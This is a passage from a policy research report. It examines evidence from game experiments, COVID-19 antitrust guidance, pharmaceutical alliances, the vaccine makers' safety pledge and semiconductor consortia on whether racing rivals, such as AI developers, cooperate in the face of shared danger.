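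*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was about £13,400, far more than researchers can usually offer, and 53% of contestants chose to split. For jackpots of up to £500, 73% chose to split. That share fell to about 45% as the jackpot grew and then stayed roughly level, so contestants playing for £50,000 were about as cooperative as those playing for £5,000.

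Other evidence is mixed. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found less cooperation on the same show when the stakes were larger. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* found that cooperation hardly varied with the jackpot on an American show with a similar final. Van den Assem and colleagues mention a Dutch show on which larger sums went with more cooperation. A bigger prize probably makes people somewhat less cooperative, but there is no sign that cooperation disappears at any sum up to £100,000.

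A few hundred pounds is a lot of money to most people. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants treated it as "big peanuts" because the show had led them to think in tens of thousands. If AI executives judge sums the same way, they might give up things that look valuable to outsiders, such as research worth millions, but refuse to give up anything that affects who builds AGI first.

Promises also worked differently on television. Contestants who promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to do so, but their opponents were no more likely to split in return. In the disaster games, a believable promise gave others a reason to pay too, because the group could then reach its target. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma who believes an opponent's promise can instead expect to gain by stealing. Whether public pledges by AI developers help may therefore depend on which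 of these games the developers think they are playing.

### Racing for a prize at some risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a game with both a prize and a danger. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two shared it if they were level.

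A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of leaving with nothing.

In a comparison they had planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two higher risk levels in how often people chose unsafe development. In an analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had made one in the previous round. If a player had been safe in that round and was level with the rival, the rival's unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development by 80% to 90%. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but that result was statistically significant in only some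 versions of the analysis.

These patterns come from an exploratory analysis made after the planned comparison found nothing, and they don't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. A setback also ruined only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shared disaster would lead rivals to cooperate. The result is still discouraging for the convergence hypothesis, because people have a selfish reason to avoid a risk that falls entirely on them, yet raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

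Researchers have also had AI models play this game, in groups of two to five. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse* that models varied widely in how they played, and that presenting the same game differently could change their choices. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score. Adding more players had no consistent effect. Simulations like these are not yet a useful guide to what human executives would do.

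Role-playing exercises are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from games in which people acted out the development of advanced AI. Players struggled to cooperate, and races broke out between companies, between states, and between state-backed companies. But the players may have been acting out what they already believed about AI races.

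### From players to companies

Students playing for €40 may not behave like chief executives facing a disaster. Being a student may matter less than it seems, because students on *Golden Balls* were about as likely to split as other contestants of similar age and background. The small losses are a bigger problem because nobody in a laboratory fears for their life. Someone who would gamble with €20 might be much more careful about a catastrophe that could kill their family, so the experiments may underestimate how much danger encourages cooperation.

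Other differences make cooperation harder for companies. Players decide for themselves, while a chief executive who gives up revenue has to justify it to investors who may be less worried. The groups in the disaster games were also closed, so nobody could join halfway through and profit from the others' restraint. And the players shared a goal. One who paid less than the others gained only a little extra money, whereas a developer that holds back less than its rivals may end up dominating the industry.

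AI developers deal with one another for longer than the people in these experiments did, which could help or hurt cooperation. *Golden Balls* contestants met as strangers and made one choice, and players in the disaster games were anonymous and had no reputation to protect afterwards. AI developers know one another, can talk for months and will remember who broke a promise, all of which should make cooperation easier. But they also have old grievances. On *Golden Balls*, contestants were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with an opponent who had earlier voted to remove them from the show.

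## Did relaxed antitrust guidance during COVID-19 lead rivals to cooperate?

Players in a laboratory can cooperate freely, but companies must consider antitrust law. If fear of prosecution keeps rivals from cooperating, they should cooperate more once the authorities tell them it is safe. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a test. In the spring of 2020, competition authorities in the United States and Europe told companies they could work together against the virus, and offered quick answers to any that were unsure.

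The guidance probably helped companies cooperate sooner and with less worry, but there is little sign that it led unwilling rivals to cooperate. Several of the companies that asked for permission had already begun working together, often because a government wanted them to. The authorities also nearly always gave permission to produce more, whereas AI developers that wanted to slow down together would need permission to produce less.

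### What the authorities offered

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, issued on 24 March 2020, offered faster guidance but did not change the law. Much of it lists things that competitors could usually do anyway, such as joint research and exchanging technical know-how. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement between firms. A reply normally takes several months, but the agencies now aimed to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. Each letter would hold for one year, and companies could ask for a renewal.

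A business review letter does not grant legal immunity. The department can still sue if an arrangement turns out to harm competition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Seven U.S. business review letters in seven months reflect interest* (2020). But the law firm White & Case considers such a letter de facto immunity from criminal prosecution, and thinks it can also help a company defend itself against civil claims.

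The Department of Justice's letter to McKesson and others (2020) was the first reply under the new procedure. It went to five medical supply distributors on 4 April, five days after they asked. The distributors were finding and delivering masks, gowns and medicines, mostly at the direction of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Courts already shield companies from antitrust law when they carry out a clear federal policy, or an agreement with a federal agency, under that agency's supervision. The department said it would not challenge conduct that met this standard.

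The distributors also needed to talk without an official on the call, and for those occasions they promised not to use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce supply. They agreed to formally dissolve the collaboration when the emergency ended and to work with the department to seal off any sensitive information they had produced. These promises mattered because companies in a concentrated market might find it easier to coordinate after the crisis, as Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) warned that week.

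Stronger protection was available under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry in an emergency. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, and a company that keeps to its terms can use this as a defence in court against both prosecutors and private plaintiffs. Only the government can initiate such an agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. FEMA set one up in August 2020 for making and distributing medical supplies. The distributors had wanted this protection from the start. In McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020), they also asked the department to help them obtain it.

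The European Commission was willing to tolerate more cooperation than the American agencies were. Under its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), adopted on 8 April, companies could safely give their production figures to a trade association that added them up and looked for likely shortages, as long as no company saw a rival's individual figures. If that wasn't enough, competitors could exchange sensitive commercial information and coordinate which factory made which medicine, so that they did not all produce the same few drugs and neglect the rest.

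The Commission acknowledged that coordination of this second kind would normally be a problem under competition law. It was acceptable during the pandemic if it was temporary, went no further than necessary and would "actually increase output" of scarce products. Companies also had to keep records of everything they exchanged or agreed on.

On the same day, the Commission sent a comfort letter, its nearest equivalent to a business review letter, to Medicines for Europe, an association of drug manufacturers. Brennan (2020) reported in *EC offers antitrust reassurances to generic drugmakers cooperating on shortages* that companies outside the association could also take part. The Commission withdrew the framework on 3 October 2022. According to the Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus*, the conditions that might have required companies to cooperate had passed, and the projects covered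 by its comfort letters were no longer running.

The framework was also relevant in Britain, where EU competition law applied until the end of 2020 (McGuireWoods, *New EU Guidance*, 2020). Britain's competition authority said in March 2020 that it would not act against temporary cooperation that the crisis made necessary. The government also exempted supermarkets from parts of competition law so they could share stock information and pool their delivery vans.

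### What one letter allowed

The clearest example of what a letter permitted concerns monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. On 15 July 2020, a lawyer for Eli Lilly wrote to the Justice Department on behalf of Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK, which were each investigating antibody treatments for COVID-19.

Their problem was a shortage of factories. Barnett (2020) explained in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* that a manufacturer usually waits until a drug looks likely to succeed before preparing to mass-produce it. In the pandemic, the companies were reserving factory space for treatments that might fail. If one company's drug failed and another's worked, the successful company would need to know quickly where to find suitable space. The six therefore wanted to tell one another in advance what space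 they had.

The Department of Justice replied eight days later in a letter to Eli Lilly and others (2020), which cites an estimate that Americans would need at least 25 million doses of a COVID-19 antibody. That is nearly half of the 53 million doses of all antibody drugs sold in the country in 2019, and more than any one manufacturer could produce.

The companies had drawn the limits of the exchange themselves, and the department's answer depended on their keeping to them.

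| Subject | What the companies could share | What they kept out of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Equipment, ownership, dates available, and the capacity each had decided by itself to offer | Capacity and output for their other antibody drugs |
| Materials | Sources and available amounts | Prices and contract terms |
| Know-how | Manufacturing processes | Research and development plans |
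| Business decisions | Nothing | Production costs, treatment prices, marketing plans, and joint decisions about customers or new investment |

The department judged the exchange by the rule of reason and concluded that it would probably increase the supply of treatments without leading to collusion. It was somewhat reassured that the companies were not pooling their research, which left each with a reason to develop a better or cheaper drug than the others.

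Making more COVID-19 antibodies could mean making fewer antibodies for cancer or asthma, and some of the six companies competed in those markets. The department accepted that each company might decide on its own to move some capacity, but said it would be concerned if they agreed to do so in order to reduce the supply of the other drugs or raise their prices.

The department's assurance lasted until 23 July 2021 unless the companies asked for a renewal. The companies had also promised to continue the exchange only as long as the crisis required it. The letter did not cover any other form of cooperation.

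### Did the guidance change what companies did?

According to the Department of Justice's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*, the department issued six expedited letters to 16 companies and two associations, one representing pork producers and the other hair braiders. These figures exclude the Federal Trade Commission's separate procedure. The European Commission mentions only two comfort letters from the two and a half years its framework lasted.

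These numbers are small for an emergency that disrupted nearly every industry, but they are weak evidence of how much the guidance mattered, because a company that found its answer in the published guidance had no need to ask for a letter. One letter could also cover many companies. The Commission's second letter, in March 2021, concerned an online event to match vaccine makers with spare manufacturing capacity. Over 300 companies attended, according to Cuatrecasas' *The European commission publishes the second comfort letter on cooperation between companies* (2021).

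The order of events is better evidence. The distributors asked for their letter on 30 March 2020. A day earlier, a plane had landed in New York with nearly 2 million masks and gowns, the first of a series of flights that the White House had organised with distributors like them. The Department of Justice noted in its reply that some of the conduct they described had already begun, and it said the same about the antibody makers in July. The department does not usually review arrangements that are already under way, but it made an exception both times because of the emergency. On 12 March, before the agencies had published any guidance, two of the antibody makers, Lilly and AbCellera, had announced a joint project to develop a treatment. They did not ask the department to review it.

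The applicants also said they thought their plans were lawful. According to the McKesson letter, a reply would give the distributors the certainty to move as fast as possible. This could be a polite way of saying that they would hold back without one. They may also have asked only as a precaution and would have gone ahead anyway, since a request took just a few pages of legal argument and about a week.

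Most of the American letters also covered work that a government agency supported. Four makers of plasma treatments were already taking part in clinical trials sponsored by the National Institutes of Health when they asked for a letter in January 2021. The Department of Justice's *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter* (2021) allowed them to help a federal agency write common quality standards for donated plasma, but they could discuss the standards directly with one another only when an official from that agency was present. *The European Commission's comfort letters*, by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the Commission itself had requested the cooperation covered by its first comfort letter and would help to steer it. Because the Commission both requested and permitted the cooperation, it is hard to separate the effects of the request from those of the permission.

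Competition law was also only one of many obstacles. Relaxed antitrust guidance wasn't enough for drug makers that couldn't get ingredients across a closed border. Two weeks before the European framework appeared, Medicines for Europe (2020) asked for a single official who could get rapid decisions on medicines from the departments responsible for health, transport, industry, trade, customs and competition.

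However, there are good reasons to think that fear of breaking antitrust law held some companies back. The Commission's framework says that several companies and trade associations had asked for guidance in the weeks before it was issued. Coordinating which factory makes which drug is close to dividing up a market, and a careful lawyer would normally advise against it. Even where cooperation had begun, companies may have started with the clearly safe parts and left the riskier ones until they had an answer. The department wrote only that "some aspects" were under way, and the antibody makers described most of their exchange as something they might wish to do in future.

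The older procedures had also discouraged companies from asking for guidance. White & Case notes that companies could miss a business opportunity while waiting for a reply. Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* suggests that some preferred to avoid attention and defend their conduct later if anyone objected. The EU had adopted a procedure for informal guidance in 2004, but its conditions were so strict that nobody ever used it, as the European Commission admitted when it replaced the procedure in 2022.

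More companies asked the Justice Department for business review letters once it began answering within days. By the end of July 2020, it had issued seven that year, compared with a recent average of one a year. But three of the seven were unrelated to COVID-19, and Wolters Kluwer wondered whether some companies had sought approval because they expected the current administration to be friendlier than the next one.

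In their accounts of the episode, neither the department nor the Commission estimates how much cooperation would have happened without the guidance. The guidance probably removed a real but secondary obstacle for companies that already wanted to cooperate. Cases in which permission alone brought rivals together are much harder to find. The antibody makers also had little to lose by cooperating. Any company whose treatment worked would have had more customers than it could supply, so it would have lost few sales by helping a rival find a factory. AI developers that expect one of them to win the race have much more to lose by cooperating, and permission to cooperate would not change that.

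### Permission to make more and permission to make less

The authorities encouraged cooperation but warned companies not to use it to restrict supply. In a joint statement, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they were ready to sue over agreements that led to "decreased output", and the European framework ruled out limiting production at consumers' expense. Cooperation that increases supply during a shortage serves the same purpose as antitrust law, so the authorities could welcome it without compromising their principles.

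Competition authorities were less open to cooperation between rivals after the 2008 financial crash than during COVID-19. Monti (2020) recalls that the European Commission had no sympathy then for struggling companies that wanted to restrict competition among themselves, and that its competition chief spoke of "tough love". Competition authorities therefore seem to care less about how grave an emergency is than about what companies propose to do about it.

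Of the American letters, one about pig farming came closest to the subject of producing less. In the spring of 2020, outbreaks closed many meat-packing plants. Farmers were left with pigs that would soon be too big for the plants' equipment, and many planned to kill them. The National Pork Producers Council asked whether it could help the government organise this and advise farmers on how to do it humanely. The Department of Justice agreed in *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020), on the understanding that each farmer would decide alone how many animals to destroy and that nobody would use the programme to destroy more than necessary. Killing these pigs would not take pork off the market, since there was nowhere to process them. Even so, the department added that it would have "serious concerns" if anyone in the industry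 coordinated to restrict output.

Governments did allow some competitors to agree to produce less, through formal exemptions. When restaurants and cafés closed, dairy farmers had more milk than they could sell. The British government temporarily exempted the dairy industry from parts of competition law so that companies could, among other things, agree to cut production for a time. The EU used a special provision for agriculture to let dairy farmers plan their output together for six months. So competition law can make room for joint restraint in an emergency. But these exemptions were meant to help producers through a glut, not to protect the public from a dangerous product.

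A restraint agreement between AI developers would give customers a less capable product, or the same product later. The developers would argue that the delay protected everyone from harm. The companies involved in the COVID-19 letters did not have to make that kind of argument, so antitrust authorities did not accept one in any of the letters.

The letters are a much better precedent for less demanding kinds of cooperation than for restraint agreements. Developers that shared methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while keeping prices and launch dates to themselves, would be doing something similar to the antibody makers. Under a restraint agreement, a developer checking that a rival was keeping its promise would want to know what the rival was training, how much computing power it was using and when it planned to release the result. The antibody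 makers did not share the equivalent information, their research plans and total capacity, and the department counted that in their favour.

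## Did rival drug makers work together during the pandemic?

Rival drug makers cooperated on a large scale, but mostly on things other than the products they hoped to sell. They shared trial designs, donated existing drugs for testing and filled vials for one another, often with a government organising or paying for the work. Nine vaccine developers also publicly promised not to seek approval too early, and they kept that promise. It was the closest the pandemic came to a safety pact among racing firms, but it required little of companies already overseen by a strong regulator.

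### Testing drugs together

In the spring of 2020, researchers were testing possible COVID-19 treatments in many separate trials, which competed for the same patients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worried that many of these trials would recruit too few people to answer their questions. On 17 April it announced a partnership called Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV). The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported in *COVID-19* that NIH's director, Francis Collins, had spent the previous month putting it together. Sixteen drug makers joined at the start. The final membership was twenty companies, eight government agencies and four non-profits, according to *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned* (Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes, 2024).

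The partners' main shared tool was the master protocol, a single set of rules for testing several drugs side by side. Suppose five companies each test a drug on 200 patients and compare them with 200 others who get a placebo. They would need 2,000 patients if they ran separate trials, but only 1,200 if they shared one placebo group. A master protocol also makes the results easier for doctors to compare, because every trial measures the same things.

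ACTIV also had to decide whose drugs to test first, and company scientists sat on a committee that could rank a competitor's drug above their own. NIH's *Therapeutics Clinical Working Group* describes how the committee began with about 400 candidates from public sources, favouring drugs that regulators had already approved for other diseases. It cut these to 39, partly by setting aside drugs already in other trials, and then scored the rest on factors such as evidence that a drug might work, its safety record and how much of it was available.

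*Preparing better* (Adam, Buchman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the partners considered more than 800 drugs and tested 37 on over 26,000 people. Most didn't work. The successes listed in NIH's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Prioritized for Testing in Clinical Trials* include infliximab and abatacept, anti-inflammatory drugs that reduced deaths among hospital patients but did not significantly speed up recovery. Heparin, an old blood thinner, helped moderately ill patients. The failures were useful too, because many people were taking ivermectin, a drug for parasites, and ACTIV found that it did nothing for COVID-19.

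This was real cooperation, but much of it required little from the companies. Bristol Myers Squibb donated abatacept and a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary donated infliximab, drugs both companies already sold for other diseases. NIH ran the trials through hospital networks it had built before the pandemic. The partners still struggled to share data, and Adam and colleagues think three master protocols could have been enough instead of eleven.

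Companies also kept control of their most promising new drugs. A few withdrew drugs that ACTIV had selected and tested them in their own trials. Eli Lilly put its antibody into two ACTIV trials, which found no benefit, but won emergency authorisation based on a trial it ran itself. Pfizer had ACTIV stop enrolling patients in a trial of one of its antivirals, and developed Paxlovid, its highly profitable COVID-19 pill, outside the partnership.

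Companies organised the COVID R&D Alliance themselves in March 2020, before ACTIV existed, so it is better evidence of what they will do unprompted. Amgen's *World's Leading Life Science Companies Now Enrolling COMMUNITY, A Global, Platform Trial* (2020) describes more than 20 companies sharing trial data and looking for promising drugs regardless of who owned them. BioCentury called the group "precompetitive", the industry's word for work that rivals can share because it comes before the products they compete to sell.

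The alliance and American government agencies helped to fund I-SPY COVID, a trial that tried to spot very effective drugs quickly in severely ill patients. *Report of the first seven agents in the I-SPY COVID trial* (Files, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) found no large benefit from any of the seven treatments, and the trial's monitors stopped one early because it might have been doing harm. In November 2020 three members of the alliance started COMMUNITY, a joint trial that Amgen sponsored. None of the three companies whose drugs it tested first was risking its main business. The drugs were Amgen's psoriasis pill, Takeda's treatment for a rare swelling disorder and an experimental drug from the Belgian company UCB.

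### Sharing a product and sharing factories

Makers of blood plasma treatments went further. In April 2020, CSL Behring and Takeda, two of the largest, founded the CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance, and seven smaller companies joined. Plasma from people who have recovered from an infection contains antibodies against it, and the alliance wanted to purify and concentrate these into a medicine. The members would develop one unbranded version together instead of nine competing ones. According to CSL's *CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance Announces Topline Results from NIH-Sponsored Clinical Trial* (2021), they pooled their expertise and equipment at their own expense.

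NIH paid for the trial, known as ITAC, which gave nearly 600 hospital patients either a concentrated antibody treatment or a placebo on top of the usual antiviral. Two companies outside the alliance, Emergent BioSolutions and Grifols, also supplied their own versions of the treatment. In April 2021 the alliance announced that the treatment had failed, then disbanded. NIH's *Hyperimmune intravenous immunoglobulin does not improve outcomes for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* (2022) later reported that, among patients who had already made their own antibodies, the odds of a bad safety outcome after a week were 1.6 times as high with the treatment as with the placebo.

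The CoVIg-19 alliance is the pandemic's clearest case of rivals developing a product together instead of racing each other to it. However, the product was a risky bet, and each member kept selling its other plasma medicines as before. The treatment failed, so it is unknown whether the members would have kept cooperating once there were gains to divide.

Other companies used their factories to help make rivals' drugs and vaccines. In July 2020 the Justice Department allowed six antibody makers to exchange information about spare capacity. Two months later, Amgen agreed to help manufacture Lilly's antibodies, and in October the American government ordered 300,000 doses for $375 million. In January 2021 Sanofi, under pressure from the French government to put its factories to use, agreed to fill and pack more than 125 million doses of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine for the European Union. Novartis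 made a similar agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech a few days later.

Merck's agreement to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was the most striking of these deals because Merck had been competing to develop its own. The White House brokered the agreement and announced it in March 2021. It used the Defense Production Act to get equipment for two Merck plants, and the government committed about $269 million to prepare them. Demand for the vaccine fell after regulators linked it to a rare clotting disorder.

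OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. Merck did both, but it had dropped its own two vaccines in January because they produced weak immune responses, so by March it had none left to give up. Sanofi's vaccine was months late after disappointing results in older people, and Novartis had sold most of its vaccine business years before. All of these companies were selling a service they could spare, and none set aside a vaccine close to approval so that a competitor could go first.

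### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published a joint promise to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial, the large final test, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. According to Fierce Biotech's *COVID-19 vaccine CEOs vow to wait for phase 3 data*, these companies were behind every major vaccine that seemed likely to reach Americans in the following nine months. A promise by only four of them would have meant much less, because the other five could have rushed ahead.

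The pressure to hurry came from the White House, which wanted a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. MPR News' *9 drugmakers sign safety pledge in rush to develop coronavirus vaccine* (2020) reported that the companies hoped the pledge would calm fears of political interference and strengthen public confidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vaccine CEOs issue safety pledge amid Trump’s quest for pre-election approval* (2020) observed that a drug company's promise to follow safety standards would ordinarily be "unremarkable".

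Regulators already required most of what the companies promised. Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge To Safely Develop & Deploy A COVID-19 Vaccine* quotes the statement's description of its terms as "consistent with existing standards and practices". The exception was emergency authorisation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, can grant on weaker evidence than it needs for full approval. Fierce Biotech pointed out that a company might apply for it, and perhaps succeed, with less evidence than the FDA's guidance called for. The nine companies promised not to apply on that basis.

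The promise probably required little sacrifice. The leading companies' trials were already under way, and few people expected results before the election. Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of the government's vaccine programme, thought results by then were "extremely unlikely but not impossible", according to SBS News' *Nine COVID-19 vaccine developers in 'historic pledge' to uphold scientific integrity* (2020). A company with no results to submit gave up only the option of applying with partial data.

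The pledge also didn't require any company to wait for the others. In the same week, AstraZeneca paused its trials so that an independent committee could review one participant's illness, as DCAT Value Chain Insights reported in *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). Its competitors carried on. The companies had agreed to meet a common minimum standard, but not to slow down beyond that, and they kept racing as fast as they could.

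The companies also had selfish reasons to keep their word. A vaccine sells only if people will take it, and a bad one could have frightened them away from all the others. Even if one company had broken the pledge, the rest would probably have done better by waiting for good data than by breaking it too. In terms of the earlier worked example, their situation was closer to harmony than to a prisoner's dilemma.

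Pfizer was the company most likely to have been tempted to apply early. That September, its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. Its contract with the American government paid for doses only once the FDA had authorised them. Pfizer's trial plan allowed a first look at the results after just 32 participants had caught COVID-19, and good results at that point could have supported an application before the election. Applying then might not have broken the pledge, which did not specify how many infections a trial had to record or how long it had to follow people afterwards.

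The FDA settled the matter in early October when, over objections from the White House, it told companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose before applying. Bourla then said that Pfizer could not apply until late November. The company dropped its early look at the data, announced its first results six days after the election and applied on 20 November. Moderna applied ten days later.

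The companies kept their pledge, but Pfizer's behaviour doesn't show that the pledge restrained it. The FDA's rule was more precise, and the agency could refuse an application that didn't meet that rule. The pledge may have helped the FDA keep its rule, since the White House could hardly accuse the agency of obstructing companies that had asked for the same thing. That would be a real contribution, though it is hard to prove.

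Developers who had not signed the pledge did what it forbade. Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before any large trial, and China had allowed limited use of unproven vaccines that summer. The nine companies did not lower their standards in response. But neither country could sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission, so the companies stood to lose little there by being slower. An American AI developer may find it much harder to ignore a foreign rival whose model anyone can download.

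AI developers could copy the pledge by promising not to release a model until agreed tests showed it was safe, but they would find it harder to keep than the drug companies did. Vaccine makers knew what a good trial looked like, while AI developers have no accepted test that a model is safe. A vaccine maker that broke its promise would also have had to submit its weak data to the FDA, so everyone would soon have found out. An AI developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without applying for anyone's approval.

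### Where cooperation stopped

The companies never pooled their vaccine designs. ACTIV's vaccine group worked to make different companies' trial results comparable, so that researchers could learn which immune responses protect people, but each company still tested its own vaccine. Some companies paired up, such as Pfizer with BioNTech and Sanofi with GSK, but these were business partnerships that combined complementary strengths to beat competitors.

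Governments reduced the pressure to finish first by ordering vaccines from several developers in advance. By the middle of August 2020, the United States had ordered at least 100 million doses from each of six vaccine projects, before any of them had finished a large trial. Each project was therefore sure of a big customer if its vaccine worked, even if others finished sooner. In Gan's model of AI labs, removing the contest for the prize eliminates much of the extra danger of a race, and advance orders did something similar for vaccines. Speed still mattered, because a company that took too long could miss most of the market. No buyer has made a similar promise to pay all the competing AI developers.

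The companies also held back from suing one another for a time. According to Noonan (2026), in *A return to normalcy*, almost all owners of the relevant patents refrained from enforcing them early in the pandemic. Noonan takes this as a sign of how grave the emergency seemed. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic lasted. In March 2022 it limited the promise to 92 poorer countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech over their vaccine, the main competitor to its own.

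Courts have been divided over Moderna's patent claims against Pfizer and BioNTech. In one week in March 2025, an American patent board rejected two of the three patents in Moderna's US lawsuit and a German court ruled in Moderna's favour (Fierce Pharma, *Pfizer, BioNTech notch US win—and loss in Germany*). Moderna has appealed against the American decision, which did not cover the third patent. In August 2025 a British appeal court upheld a ruling that Pfizer and BioNTech had infringed a valid Moderna patent (Big Molecule Watch, *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech*, 2025). Pfizer and BioNTech then had another Moderna patent struck down on appeal in Europe (Vioque, *Pfizer, BioNTech Defeat Moderna COVID Jab Patent*, 2026). BioNTech has also sued Moderna over its newer vaccine.

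Moderna has also had to pay for other companies' technology. It settled with Arbutus and Genevant, which had accused it of copying the tiny fat particles that carry its vaccine into cells. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million, plus up to $1.3 billion more if it loses an appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). Moderna had argued that the American government should bear the liability because the government had ordered the vaccine. Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Again Fails to Shift Most Covid-Shot Patent Costs to US* (2026) reported that a judge rejected most of that argument in February 2026, finding that Moderna had not shown that it made most of its doses for the government.

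Noonan notes that no company in these disputes has asked a court to take a rival's vaccine off the market. The companies want a share of the money, which suggests that some of the restraint the emergency produced has outlasted it. Restraint also suits them, since a company that tried to remove a COVID-19 vaccine from pharmacies would have been very unpopular.

### Answering the five questions

In all of these cases, the danger came from outside the companies, so even the most generous ones did not have to choose between public safety and their own growth. The answers to the other four questions vary.

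| Case | What the firms pooled | Did it touch the product they competed on? | Who paid or compelled them? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIV | Trial rules, expertise and some drugs | Partly, but firms could test their best drugs alone | NIH convened it and ran the trials | Most trials closed, and a standing trial network replaced them |
| COVID R&D Alliance | Trial data, ideas and money | Very little, as most of the drugs were for other diseases | Mainly the firms, with some government money | The first seven treatments showed no large benefit |
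| CoVIg-19 | Plasma, expertise and equipment | Yes, for one new product | The firms, though NIH paid for the trial | The treatment failed and the alliance disbanded |
| Manufacturing deals | Factory space | Yes, but the helpers had no rival product ready | The firms they helped, and the US government in Merck's case | The need for extra doses passed |
| Vaccine pledge | Nothing | Yes, it limited when firms could apply | Nobody, but the FDA enforced a similar rule | The firms kept it and competed as before |

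The two alliances that companies started themselves, the COVID R&D Alliance and CoVIg-19, are the best support here for the convergence hypothesis. Frightened rivals came together quickly and spent their own money. But both alliances began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when no company had a treatment that worked and each had little to lose by sharing. By the time some companies had valuable products, they were cooperating mainly through paid contracts. This timing is discouraging for AI, because the convergence hypothesis predicts the most cooperation late in the race, when the leading developers have the most to protect.

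## What did semiconductor research consortia achieve, and why did rivals join?

The drug makers' alliances ended within a few years. Chip makers have cooperated for much longer through research consortia, organisations in which competing firms jointly fund and share research. These consortia show that fierce rivals can work together for years and pay for it themselves. But the members feared losing to a competitor and cooperated to go faster.

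### Japan's joint laboratory

In the mid-1970s, Japanese computer makers heard rumours that IBM was planning a new generation of computers that would use very large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips that held far more components than earlier ones. Five of the companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, took part in a national project from 1976 to 1980 to learn how to make such chips.

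Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, recounts that Japan's ruling party pushed for a joint laboratory and that all the companies opposed it at first. They wanted subsidies that would leave them free to pursue their own interests. The trade ministry also had doubts, because it had paired up the computer makers in 1971 and the partners had kept competing. The companies gave in because they wanted the government's money, which came as interest-free loans covering about 43% of the project's 70 billion yen ($288 million) cost. They then spent half a year arguing about where to put the laboratory.

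About 100 researchers worked at the joint laboratory, most of them on loan from the five companies. They studied basic problems the companies shared, such as how to draw very fine circuits with electron beams. Applied work went to two separate groups of companies, whose laboratories exchanged little information. The whole project produced over 1,000 patent applications, 16% of which credited inventors from more than one company. Yasuo Tarui, who managed the joint laboratory, thought this showed significant interaction, though most of the applications did not credit inventors from rival companies together.

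Tarui said the project let Japan catch up with IBM. He was not a neutral judge, but Japanese chip makers did become less dependent on foreign machines. Imports made up 70–80% of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment in the project's first years and about 50% in 1980. Sakakibara also thinks the fixed end date helped stop joint research from turning into collusion over products.

### The American response

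Japanese companies soon overtook American ones in memory chips, and Intel, which had pioneered them, left that business in 1985. Two years later, a Defense Department advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers might threaten national security. Many Americans gave the VLSI project much of the credit for Japan's success, and *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) says the project partly inspired the American consortium that followed.

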